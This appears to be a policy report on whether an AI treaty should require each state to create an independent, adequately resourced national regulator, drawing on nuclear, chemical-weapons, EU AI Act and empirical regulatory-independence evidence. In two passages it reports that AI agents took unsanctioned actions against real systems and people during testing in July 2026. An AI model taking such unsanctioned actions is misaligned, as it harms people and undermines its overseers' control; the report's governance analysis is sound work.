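# Requiring an independent and adequately resourced national AI regulator by treaty

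## Treaty duties to set up a national regulator

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so states that want a treaty to change what companies do usually add a clause requiring each member to create or name a domestic public body. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 and the first treaty on artificial intelligence all have such a clause. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the AI treaty for signature in September 2024.

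These clauses impose very different duties. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a small state can comply by naming an office for other governments to contact. Under the nuclear treaty, it needs a body that can grant and withdraw licences, has enough staff and money, and has some independence from whoever promotes nuclear power. Drafters of an AI treaty must decide how much of this to require. The decision matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task). Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that developers build most of these models in the United States and China, while the risks affect every country.

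### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty might require every frontier model to pass a safety test before release, but the other parties could not demand the model from a developer themselves. The developer's home state would have to pass a law giving a regulator the power to demand it, because otherwise the developer could refuse. The regulator would also need staff who know how to test the model. If the state passed the law but hired nobody, it would meet its treaty obligation only formally.

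The *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (Centre for International Law, 1994), an unofficial text of the nuclear treaty, sets out duties for the state, the regulator and the licence holder. Its preamble places responsibility for safety on the state with jurisdiction over the plant. Article 7 requires that state to pass laws providing for safety requirements, licences, inspections and enforcement, and Article 8 requires it to have a regulatory body that applies those laws. Under Article 9, the state must ensure that the licence holder, usually a power company, has the prime responsibility for safety. The licence holder reports significant incidents to the regulator, and the state reports to the other parties on what it has done under each article. Only the regulator deals with both the government and the company, so a weak regulator makes both the state's inspections and its reports less reliable.

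Even the chemical weapons treaty, which has a strong international inspectorate, relies on domestic law and officials. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty and has its own inspectors, describes national measures as of great importance, because its inspections cover private chemical firms as well as government sites. Many ordinary industrial chemicals can also be used in weapons. Each state therefore has to pass criminal laws that bind individuals and companies, collect declarations from the plants on its territory and forward them every year, and receive the inspectors.

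### Contact points, supervisors and licensing regulators

The word "authority" in a treaty can cover bodies with almost nothing in common.

A contact point carries messages between its own government, the treaty's secretariat and other states, but the role gives it no power over companies. The United States has an example under the chemical weapons treaty. *22 USC 6711*, reproduced by OpenJurist, requires the President to designate the Department of State, the foreign ministry, as the National Authority. The department's first listed purpose is liaison, and it carries out the rest of the statute with a group of other agencies.

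A supervisor has legal powers over companies. It can typically demand documents, inspect premises, order a company to fix a fault, and fine it, but companies do not need its permission to begin. The EU's market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, are mostly supervisors.

A licensing regulator decides whether a company may begin operating. The nuclear treaty requires states to prohibit the operation of a plant without a licence and to provide for suspending, changing or revoking licences. It defines a regulatory body by its legal authority to grant licences, so a body with inspectors but no licensing power would not meet the definition. Licensing also places the burden of proof on the company. An applicant for a nuclear licence has to supply a safety analysis and show that the plant, as built, meets the requirements, whereas under supervision alone the regulator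 has to find the fault.

This report distinguishes a national authority from a national regulator. A national authority is any body that a state names under a treaty, and it may be only a contact point. A national regulator is the public body, or group of bodies, that a state empowers to supervise AI developers and enforce rules on them, with or without a licensing power. One body can be both. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the National Authority may well be a standalone agency in a country with a large chemical industry, but the OPCW also accepts one or two people inside an existing ministry where a state has no chemical weapons and little or no industry to declare. That is sensible enough for chemicals, but under an AI treaty with the same rule, every state could name a national authority without anyone being able to inspect a frontier developer.

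### The wording of four clauses

Most of the language available to a drafter is in four existing clauses. Three are in the nuclear and chemical treaties and the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024). The fourth is in the EU's AI Act, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70* gives its text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in the member states, and the European Commission can take a government that neglects it to the EU's Court of Justice, a power no treaty secretariat has. Even so, the Act contains the most detailed binding duty of this kind written for AI.

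| | Convention on Nuclear Safety, Article 8 | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII(4), in the OPCW's account | Council of Europe AI Convention, Article 26 | EU AI Act, Article 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body required | "a regulatory body" | "a National Authority" as "national focal point for effective liaison" | "one or more effective mechanisms" | at least one "notifying authority" and one "market surveillance authority" |
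| Separation from promoters | "effective separation" of functions | No | No | No |
| Independence | Not in terms | No | "independently and impartially" | "independently, impartially and without bias" |
| Skill | "competence" | No | "expertise" | "in-depth understanding of AI technologies" and six other fields |
| Money and staff | "financial and human resources" | No | "resources" | "adequate technical, financial and human resources" |
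| Reporting | Under Article 5, before each review meeting, at most three years apart | Notice of laws and measures adopted | Under Article 24, within two years and then periodically | Every two years, on money and staff |

Only the nuclear clause requires the regulator to be separate from bodies that promote or use the technology. It covers any body involved in "the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy", which includes the state-owned power company as well as the energy ministry. The AI counterpart would be a ministry, agency or fund whose job is to expand the AI industry, invest in it or use its products. "Effective separation" means that the regulator's functions stay apart in practice from those of such bodies, though the treaty's definitions do not include the phrase. Under Article 8, states "shall establish or designate" a regulator with adequate means, but they need only "take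 the appropriate steps to ensure" separation. A state that tried to separate these functions and failed could therefore argue that it had complied, an argument it would not have if it failed to set up a regulator.

Both AI clauses use the word "independently", which Article 8 does not, but neither mentions promoters, so they leave open whom the body must be independent of. For Article 26, the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the official commentary on the AI convention, says the body needs "a sufficient degree of distance" from the relevant actors in the executive and the legislature. The commentary on that article does not mention distance from companies. It also allows states to place the oversight function inside a government body that assesses or supervises AI. A unit in a digital ministry might therefore qualify, even if the same ministry also runs the national AI investment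 programme, provided the state could show enough distance between the two. This arrangement would be harder to justify under the nuclear wording.

A regulator's legal independence can also differ from its actual independence. Legal independence consists of the protections written in law, such as fixed terms for the regulator's heads, limits on dismissing them and a bar on ministers giving them instructions. Actual independence is how far the regulator makes decisions without pressure from government or industry. None of the four clauses lists the legal protections. Article 70 comes closest by requiring members of the authorities to refrain from any action incompatible with their duties, but this does little to restrain a minister.

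On skill and resources, the EU text goes well beyond the single words "competence" and "expertise", which a government can interpret as it likes. Article 70 names the fields in which the authorities' staff must have expertise, from data and cybersecurity to fundamental rights. It also requires a sufficient number of such people to be "permanently available", which seems to rule out relying wholly on consultants hired for each case. Each government must reassess these needs every year. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, changed only a paragraph on advice to smaller firms. Article 70 sets no staff number or budget, so each government judges in the first instance what is "adequate". OPCW's *National Implementation Framework*, a guide for member states on the chemical weapons treaty, advises that National Authorities need money, staff and knowledge to be effective, but notes that the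 treaty gives no guidance on how a state should structure the body.

The reporting duties in the table differ in what states must report. A party to the nuclear treaty must report on each of its obligations, so the other parties can examine the regulator's powers, money and separation at the review meeting. This is a form of peer review, in which experts from other states examine a state's report or its institutions. An EU member state must report on its authorities' money and staff, which governments tend to skimp on, and assess whether they are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the European AI Board, made up of the member states, which discusses them and may make recommendations. The AI convention's reporting duty is weaker than it first appears, because Article 24 requires details of how a party applies the convention to public authorities and private actors, but not an account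 of the oversight body's independence or budget. The parties could add that requirement when they settle the format of the reports.

### Where AI law stands in late 2026

The AI convention is not yet in force. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. The Council of Europe (2026) had announced that ratification on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, but 15 of the signatories are, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The convention enters into force three to four months after this requirement is met, so a fifth ratification in December 2026 would bring it into force on 1 April 2027.

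That looks unlikely. Switzerland, for example, planned only to have a draft law ready for public consultation by the end of 2026 (Burkhalter, 2026, *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*). Neither of the two countries where developers build most frontier models has accepted even this fairly mild duty. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified, and China does not appear among the signatories.

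The Council of Europe convention's entry into force would not by itself give any state a regulator for frontier developers. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU has declared that it will apply the principles through the AI Act. The body under Article 26 oversees compliance with the resulting obligations, and in a state that chose the second, lighter option it might spend most of its time on government departments. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and national defence is excluded altogether. The convention also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available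 for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion covers much of the period in which a frontier developer trains and tests a model. No article singles out general-purpose models, and the definition of an AI system covers both a frontier model and a tool for sorting job applications.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, but it makes the Commission responsible for enforcing them. The national authorities under Article 70 mostly deal with AI products and their uses. Article 70 is the most detailed clause on national AI authorities, but these bodies are not the main supervisors of frontier developers, so a treaty drafter who copied it would have to add that task.

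Domestic law outside the EU has not filled the gap. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the EU itself, as of 30 July 2026. They recorded every provision on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three areas. However, only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. Several governments had set up bodies to test models, but almost none of those bodies had the power to act on what they found, so they do not qualify even as supervisors in the sense used above.

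The study is a working paper that excludes defence, national security, the United States and China, so it does not show how the two main host countries supervise their own companies. It also identifies a limit on what any treaty duty can do for the other states, because each must govern models built elsewhere, "by companies it cannot license or tax". A well-funded regulator in Nairobi or Brasília can control how a model enters the local market, but it needs help from the host state's regulator to inspect the place where the developer trains the model.

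Pressure for international action has grown nonetheless. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two frontier developers each reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real systems and people during testing. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. On 21 September the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 original signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers from twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. The American, Chinese, British and French leaders were not among these first signatories.

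The Call asks companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It asks United Nations members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. It does not ask any state to set up an independent national regulator, although someone must have the legal power to require testing, and an international institution verifying the results would need a counterpart in the country where the developer works.

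## Whether a treaty should require an independent regulator

A treaty could require each state only to ensure that no developer on its territory trains or releases a dangerous model, and let the state choose which officials enforce this. Requiring an independent regulator goes further, because it specifies how a state must organise part of its government. Anyone who proposes this requirement has to explain why the simpler one would not be enough.

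### Why other states might doubt a promise to enforce

A government that hosts a frontier developer gains tax revenue, jobs and perhaps a military lead when the company moves quickly, while the harm from a dangerous model could fall on any country. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) argue more generally in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that domestic policymakers have limited ability and willingness to control the effects of their rules abroad. So a host government may prefer weaker supervision than the other parties would choose for it, even if it wants to avoid a disaster. The temptation grows if it suspects that a rival host is being lenient.

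Leniency is also hard for other states to detect. Suppose a minister quietly tells the regulator's staff to accept a developer's own test results without repeating the tests. The statute, the licence and the report to the treaty's secretariat would look the same as in a strict country. Other states would eventually notice a bad record if small accidents were frequent, but catastrophic failures are so rare that lax and strict regulators can both go years without one.

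Economists studying monetary policy identified a similar problem, called time inconsistency, in which a promise that suits a government today may not suit it when the time comes to keep it. Cubbin and Stern (2004), in *Regulatory Effectiveness*, describe the problem in central banking and electricity. Before an election, a government gains from a monetary boost that leaves the next government with the inflation. Investors know this and discount its anti-inflation speeches. It also gains from holding electricity prices below cost, so investors stay away from the sector or demand high returns. The standard remedy in both cases is to give the decision to a body that the government cannot easily overrule or dismiss. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, adds that governments also delegate for fear that a successor with different preferences will reverse their policy.

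Both motives could apply to AI. A government that joins the treaty in good faith could make it harder for its successor, or for itself in a difficult year, to stop enforcing. Other states could also observe whether the regulator's head has a fixed term and leaves early, even though they cannot see a minister's phone call. Erdélyi and Goldsmith note that binding international law makes commitments more credible because going back on them has more serious consequences. A state can repeal its own statute with few consequences abroad, but repealing one that a treaty requires openly breaches the treaty.

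The comparison with central banks has two weak points. An independent central bank helps a government that wants low inflation in the long run stick to that goal, but a government that never meant to restrain its AI developers will look for the weakest regulator the treaty allows. Independence also doesn't determine whose safety the regulator protects. A regulator with a legal mission to promote national competitiveness could be fully independent of ministers and still approve models that endanger people in other countries, so the treaty would have to specify the regulator's purpose as well as protect its independence.

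Some lawyers argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate the gravest AI risks. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) bases this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay when the harm may be irreversible. If this argument is right, negotiators do not have to create a duty to act, but they would still have to decide which body acts and who can interfere with it.

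### Accountability, cost and paper regulators

Voters cannot remove a commissioner with a fixed term the way they can remove a government, which matters for a technology with large effects on work and defence. The United States, which hosts frontier AI developers, is also moving away from independent agencies. *The Sad Myth of Independent Agencies*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, describes an executive order that tells the heads of such agencies to align their priorities with the administration's policy goals. It concedes that the order's cost-benefit reviews may improve decisions. AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* argues that closer White House control makes regulation less predictable by tying it to shifting political priorities. An administration that wants this control is unlikely to sign a treaty that requires an independent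 regulator.

The usual reply is that elected politicians decide how much risk is acceptable, and the regulator applies that standard to particular models. Cubbin and Stern list accountability alongside autonomy among the requirements of good regulatory governance, and they include duties to the legislature, rights of appeal and published reasons. This answers most of the objection, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks releasing a single very powerful model is itself a political decision. That view is hard to dismiss when the model has military uses.

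Another objection is that some states could not staff or fund such a regulator. People who can test a frontier model are scarce, and Cubbin and Stern doubt whether low-income countries have the staff and resources to sustain independent agencies even for electricity. But few states would need the full institution. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects international governance to focus on the five to ten biggest companies, because hardly anyone else can afford the computing power. A treaty could require a full regulator only in states that host such a company. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would lose much of their rationale if training became much cheaper or easier to spread across many sites. Many more states would then need a capable regulator.

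The best-supported objection is that states will create regulators that exist only on paper. Cubbin and Stern report that regulatory practice in developing and transitional countries is consistently worse than the law requires. Agencies often fail to publish reasons for their decisions, or even annual reports, and companies ignore rules they dislike, often in collusion with governments. Rich countries have the problem too, as with Japan's nuclear regulator before the Fukushima accident. A regulator that exists only on paper could even do harm if it made other states less vigilant.

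Still, leaving out the requirement is not obviously better. A government that wants to be lax could then have no regulator, and outsiders would have no institution to examine. Legal protections also give a conscientious official something to rely on when a minister applies pressure. The statistical studies below address how often that works in practice.

### What the draft AI treaties do instead

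Several researchers have drafted treaties for frontier AI or designed institutions to support one, but most say little about the national regulator. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) leaves the matter to each state. It bans systems that took more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps in training) to develop. For systems between 10^21 FLOP and that ceiling, states must require developers to "show that they are following appropriate regulations and safeguards". States must also build the infrastructure to enforce the treaty and report where large concentrations of advanced chips are. The draft does not specify who receives the developers' evidence, and its substantive articles do not mention a regulator's independence, so a ministry that also funds a developer could be its regulator.

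States with very different constitutions can accept this approach. As described above, however, each party would have to judge the others' enforcement by results it cannot see. Miotti partly addresses this problem with a promise to negotiate a protocol for independent evaluators to investigate inside each state.

Belfield proposes that national regulators supervise AI and that an international agency monitor the national regimes. Regulators would move in stages from receiving notice of large training runs to approving them in advance, and from reading companies' safety tests to authorising release. A state without a certified regime could not import advanced chips, which is a much stronger incentive than a reporting duty. In describing the domestic rules, however, Belfield applies "independent" to risk assessors and model evaluators, and he counts government AI safety institutes among the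 independent parties. They are independent of the companies, but that does not protect a decision from government interference.

A more radical alternative is to have foreign inspectors supervise the companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could start only after American and Chinese inspectors on site had approved it in writing. A central technical body would review the code and data and monitor the run, and it could order a pause. The home regulator's independence matters much less if a rival country's inspectors are on site, which is a serious argument against requiring an independent regulator, at least for the two main host states.

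Even so, the draft relies on national officials throughout. Each party must forbid excessive training runs by companies in its jurisdiction, report the permitted ones before they start, and monitor sensitive research. Domestic law-enforcement agencies would help find existing chips. Scher and colleagues cite a national regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as a precedent for constant monitoring of private sites, because it keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. But their articles on training, chip production and chip use place these duties on "each Party" without requiring a particular body to carry them out.

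Foreign inspectors can check whether a training run exceeds a size ceiling, but deciding whether a permitted model is safe enough to sell, or following up hundreds of incident reports, requires a permanent staff with powers under local law. The two leading governments could also agree to be lenient, and the other parties would have no veto. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

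Research on verification can leave the same gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers how one party can confirm that another is following the rules, and sets aside domestic regulation. Erdélyi and Goldsmith come closer to connecting the international and domestic levels. They proposed an international AI agency to help set uniform standards, supported by robust domestic arrangements.

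### Evidence from telephone charges

EU telephone markets have provided a fairly direct test of the claim that governments favour their own firms and that legal protections restrain them. In the late 1990s, EU states opened these markets to competition while many still owned part of the old monopoly. A new company had to pay the monopoly a fee to complete calls on its network. A high fee helped the monopoly and any state that still owned part of it, and the national regulator could intervene.

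Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, studied these fees in 15 EU states from 1997 to 2003, with 101 observations in all. They scored each regulator on 12 legal features that bear on its independence from government, such as fixed terms and rules on staff and budget. They then related the fees to the score and to the government's share in the monopoly, with allowances for how urban the country was and for trends common to all the states. In their preferred simple model, the advantage of a wholly state-owned company over a wholly private one, in eurocents per minute, comes to

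advantage = 1.757 − 0.199 × independence score.

At the average score of about 6.5, the state-owned company could charge 0.46 eurocents more. Each extra protection reduced that advantage by 0.2 eurocents, so it would disappear at a score of about 9. Where the government had sold its whole stake, extra protections made no detectable difference.

Countries do not acquire independent regulators at random. A state with honest courts and a capable civil service may both protect its regulator and set fair fees, in which case an effect attributed to the protection would really come from the wider quality of government. Edwards and Waverman tried to correct for this with an instrumental variable, a stand-in that should track the regulator's independence without tracking the hidden causes. With this correction, the estimated effect of each protection rose to 0.34 eurocents. However, they built the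 stand-in from the independence score itself, by sorting the observations into thirds. The correction offers limited reassurance because it would not remove the influence of a hidden cause strong enough to move a country from the bottom third to the top.

Edwards and Waverman suspect that countries with weak traditions of independence write stronger laws to compensate, which would bias the results the other way and hide part of the laws' benefit. The United Kingdom had only a moderate score, yet most industry experts considered its regulator the EU's benchmark for independence. That supports giving states some freedom over the regulator's legal form. An earlier study by Bauer also found that state ownership raised the fees, but it found no benefit from independence. It had only 15 observations, all from one year, so it is weak evidence against the larger study.

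For AI, the result supports a stricter duty where a government owns part of a developer or has put public money into one. Its implications are less clear for a private developer that the government values for strategic reasons. Such a company has the same kind of ownership as the fully private telephone firms, for which the regulator's independence made no difference. But a government can have strong motives to favour a company without owning shares in it, and Edwards and Waverman warn that their result may be specific to the setting they studied.

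### Evidence from electricity in developing countries

Cubbin and Stern asked whether better-protected regulators led to more power stations. They studied 28 countries in Latin America, the Caribbean, Asia and Africa from 1980 to 2001 and gave each a score from 0 to 4. A country earned one point each for having a law on electricity regulation, a regulator outside the ministry, funding for the regulator from licence fees, and regulatory staff exempt from civil-service pay scales. Their main model compares each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything that stays constant, such as geography or a long legal tradition.

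In the basic model, each point on the regulatory score went with about 4 percent more generating capacity per person. Across the models, a full score went with 15 to 25 percent more, and countries whose regulatory system was at least three years old had 25 to 35 percent more. Cubbin and Stern (2005), in a World Bank version of the work, add that the benefit probably keeps growing for over ten years.

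These effects are large, but it is uncertain how much of them comes from independence. When each was tested separately, having an electricity law was associated with 18 percent more capacity, and having a separate regulator with 10 percent more. Most countries adopted the two together, so their effects are hard to separate. Freedom from civil-service pay scales was associated with less capacity, the opposite of what Cubbin and Stern expected. They found no effect on private investment in generation in nine Latin American countries, although attracting private money was the main reason for creating such regulators. They also found no effect on losses in the power network.

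Better government could still explain the association. Comparing a country with itself over time removes its permanent advantages, but a reforming government may create a regulator and invite investors in the same few years. Cubbin and Stern acknowledged that creating a regulator may only signal a commitment to reform. As a partial check, they related generation capacity to the regulator's score three years earlier. The association remained, though it was weaker in one of the two models. The 2005 version reports no sign of a significant problem. The published article, *The Impact of Regulatory Governance and Privatization on Electricity Industry Generation Capacity* (Cubbin and Stern, 2006), finds the association again after controlling for privatisation and competition.

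Other work on electricity is divided. *Electricity sector reform in developing countries* (2007) covers 36 developing and transitional countries from 1985 to 2003 and finds no obvious gains from privatisation and regulation on their own, whereas competition improved performance. A World Bank study of 250 electricity companies in Latin America and the Caribbean concludes that regulation and its governance matter. It seems that a well-governed regulator often helps an industry perform, but that the effect depends on what other reforms accompany it.

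### Whether legal independence becomes actual independence

A treaty can require countries to make their regulators independent by statute, but this achieves little if such statutes do not change behaviour. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop tested this on 87 agencies in 17 West European countries, in fields from competition to food safety. Nobody can observe political pressure directly, so they estimated it from the careers of 321 chief executives. Their measure combined how often a new chief executive arrived within six months of a change of government with how quickly chief executives turned over in general. In Greece, for example, the government that took office in 2004 replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator.

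Research has found that legal independence is an important determinant of a regulator's independence in practice. The rule of law is also important, as is the number of veto players, meaning the parties or institutions whose consent a government needs before it can act. Legal independence therefore helps, but a treaty cannot create the courts and coalition partners that make ministers respect it. *The independence of regulatory authorities* takes a similar view, that statutes shape an agency's autonomy without fully determining it.

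Hanretty and Koop report a contrary finding by Maggetti, whose study of regulators in ten West European countries traced actual independence to the agency's age, its membership of European networks and the number of veto players, and did not find the statute important. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers score a statute. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop examine 175 agencies worldwide and argue that earlier indices had conceptual and methodological flaws. Their later study drops four common items, including who appoints the agency's head, because the answers were poorly ordered or unrelated to the rest of the legal protections. This is a reason not to use a score on any one index as the test of treaty compliance.

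Outside Western Europe, the best comparison is with central banks. Reviewing research on them, Cubbin and Stern report that legal independence is associated with lower inflation in rich countries. In developing countries, the law explained little or none of the variation in inflation, but how often governments replaced the central bank's governor did matter. In later work, the law regains some importance once countries with very high inflation are excluded. Even so, examining only statutes under a treaty would reveal least about the states where practice departs furthest from the law.

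Career data also have limits, because a chief executive who serves for 12 years may be independent or may never have displeased a minister. Hanretty and Koop checked the longest-serving chief executives and found no sign of subservience, but they studied only established democracies, and China, the other main host of frontier developers, is far from being one.

The measure also covers only independence from politicians. Maggetti suggested that an agency that depends little on politicians may depend more on the companies it regulates. This is a serious worry for AI, because developers hold most of the expertise and can hire the regulator's best staff. A treaty that protected the regulator's head from ministers but did nothing about industry influence might replace political pressure with pressure from companies.

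### From prices and investment to rare disasters

These studies measure fees, power stations and careers, not accidents, so any conclusion about catastrophic AI risk depends on whether the same mechanism would operate there.

Electricity regulation is a poor comparison for AI regulation. An electricity regulator protects investors from a government that wants prices too low, and it succeeds when the industry grows. An AI regulator would sometimes have to stop a company that its own government wants to grow. The telephone study is closer, because it shows legal protections restraining a government that favours its own firm at the expense of others. This is the step in the argument for the duty that most needed evidence. The study's evidence is moderate, because it covers one industry in 15 similar countries and corrects imperfectly for hidden causes.

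A bigger difference is how quickly people notice a regulator's mistakes. A new telephone company knows what fee it pays and complains if the fee is too high. Cubbin and Stern expect well-governed regulators to do better partly because others identify and correct their mistakes sooner. When the harm is rare and severe, a regulator can make the same mistake for years before anyone notices, and the first visible sign may be a disaster. Independence does not supply the missing information, so the regulator would need reports of incidents and near misses and the results of repeated model tests, and the treaty would have to secure its access to them.

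Political attention may also weaken the protection. In the research that Hanretty and Koop review, politicians interfere more in fields that voters and parties care about, and frontier AI is now one of them. New agencies are probably the most exposed, since Maggetti found older regulators more independent. The benefits in electricity also took at least three years to build up, while frontier models change within months. A state that waits for the treaty to enter into force before setting up its regulator would rely on that regulator in its weakest years.

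## Choosing the authority's tasks and legal form

A government can name a contact point for AI by writing to the treaty's secretariat, but creating a body with legal power over companies usually takes an act of parliament, then money and staff. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have had to both name a National Authority and pass laws that bind companies since the convention took effect in 1997, and naming the authority has proved much easier.

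### What a chemical weapons authority does

The OPCW's *Model Decree on the Establishment of a National Authority* (2008), a template that governments can adapt, gives a fairly full description of the job. Officials compile declarations of production, use, imports and exports, send them to the OPCW on time and answer its questions. When international inspectors arrive, officials accompany them to the plant and help them obtain documents. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells its escort officers to clear up doubts during an inspection and to protect the plant's confidential information and interests. Escorts therefore work partly on the company's behalf, which is reasonable when the inspectors are foreign, but an AI regulator inspecting a developer would have to do the questioning itself.

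The template also gives the authority's staff the power to require any person or company to supply relevant information. Licensing and national inspectors are optional, partly because in some states another ministry already runs the licensing system. The suggested governing board has seats for the ministries of defence, trade and industry, a chamber of commerce and the chemical industry's own association. That membership would be an odd choice for a body that decides whether a developer may release an AI model.

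States can choose almost any structure for their National Authority under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most have set up a committee of several ministries, usually chaired by the foreign ministry. The British authority sits inside the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and handles declarations, inspections and licensing, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. In France, the foreign minister is formally the National Authority and handles correspondence with the OPCW, while the ministers for industry, defence, the interior and customs each run part of the system.

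A contact point can still be useful to an international inspectorate. In January 2026, the Syrian National Authority gave the OPCW's team in Damascus 34 sealed boxes holding more than 50,000 pages (OPCW, 2026). The team had been visiting sites and interviewing experts connected with the country's chemical weapons programme. An AI treaty would need a similar channel for urgent warnings and requests for evidence, even in states with no AI developers.

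### Why naming an authority outran legislating

Six years after the convention took effect, many parties still lacked the required laws and some had not named an authority. In October 2003 the parties adopted the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003). Under the plan, states were to name an authority as soon as possible and pass the laws by November 2005. The OPCW's *Report on the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005) gives the results just before that deadline, and its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives more recent figures.

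| | October 2003 | October 2005 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with a National Authority | 126 (81%) | 147 (84%) | 192 (99%) |
| States whose laws cover all the main requirements | 51 (33%) | 59 (34%) | 130 (67%) |

In 2013 the parties agreed on a new list of requirements for judging the laws, so the rise from 34 to 67 percent measures progress only roughly. The gap between the two rows is wide at every date.

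The percentages for 2005 understate the plan's effect, because 19 states joined the convention while the plan was running. Among the 155 earlier members, the share with an authority rose from 81 to 90 percent. Even so, only eight more states had complete laws after two years, although the OPCW had helped 107 governments and made 65 visits to give advice or training.

The OPCW attributed the delay mostly to how governments make laws. In many states, a ministry needs cabinet approval before drafting can begin. Lawyers then write the bill, other ministries comment, and the bill waits for a place on parliament's agenda. Some countries had no lawyer with the right experience, or none with time to spare. Some bills went back for redrafting after elections or changes of government. A government can usually name an authority without going through these steps.

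Many of the early authorities were weak as a result. Some were provisional, pending a law on their structure, and lacked the legal authority to carry out all their tasks. The OPCW found that simply naming a ministry as the focal point had "generally proven to be inadequate" for fully implementing the convention.

After the target date passed, the parties adopted the OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005), which asked latecomers for plans to finish by the next annual conference. Twenty years later, 63 states still lacked complete laws. Of these, 27 had reported no law, although 25 of them said they had a draft. Somalia was the only party without a National Authority.

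The states reported these figures themselves, and only nine of the 27 answered the OPCW's request for an update in 2025. Just 118 states reported full legal powers to get inspectors into chemical plants. Some of the others have no plants to declare, so fewer are failing in this respect than it appears.

If an AI treaty required only a contact point, nearly every party would probably comply within a few years, but little would change for developers. Every party could still name a contact point, as long as the states where developers are based also have full regulators.

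### The powers an AI regulator needs

A treaty clause that requires "a regulator" without listing its powers lets each government decide which powers to give it. Existing regimes offer models for most of the powers an AI regulator would need. For example, the EU's market surveillance authorities can request documents, evaluate AI systems and impose fines (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, European Parliamentary Research Service). The table lists eight powers that together seem to be the minimum for supervising a frontier developer.

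| Power | What the regulator could do | Closest existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | Demand training plans, safety tests and internal records from a developer or its suppliers | The OPCW's model decree, which covers any person or company |
| Test models | Run its own tests, or repeat the developer's | Evaluation of AI systems under the AI Act |
| Inspect sites | Enter offices and data centres and question staff | National inspectors, an option in the model decree |
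| Receive incident reports | Learn of accidents and near misses within a fixed time | Incident reports by nuclear licence holders |
| Order changes | Make a developer fix a fault, tighten security or restrict a use | Changes to a nuclear licence |
| Halt a release | Block a model before release, or have it withdrawn | Refusal or suspension of a nuclear licence |
| Impose penalties | Fine a company that hides information or ignores an order | Fines under the AI Act |
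| Exchange information abroad | Send test results and warnings to other regulators | Liaison between chemical weapons authorities |

Each power depends on some of the others. A regulator that can demand documents but cannot run its own tests has to trust the developer's results. Testing also depends on access to documents, because without them the regulator may never learn that a more capable version exists. A developer can ignore an order that carries no penalty, and it still comes out ahead if the fine is smaller than the profit from an early release.

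Timing matters most for the power to halt a release. EU market surveillance authorities check systems already on the market, which works for products that a company can recall. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them, and a recall can't retrieve the copies. The regulator therefore needs advance notice of a release and the power to stop it.

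A power that covered only public release would also miss dangers that arise before it. The unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute and two developers reported in July 2026 took place during testing. The treaty should let the regulator halt a test or a company's internal use of a model on the same grounds.

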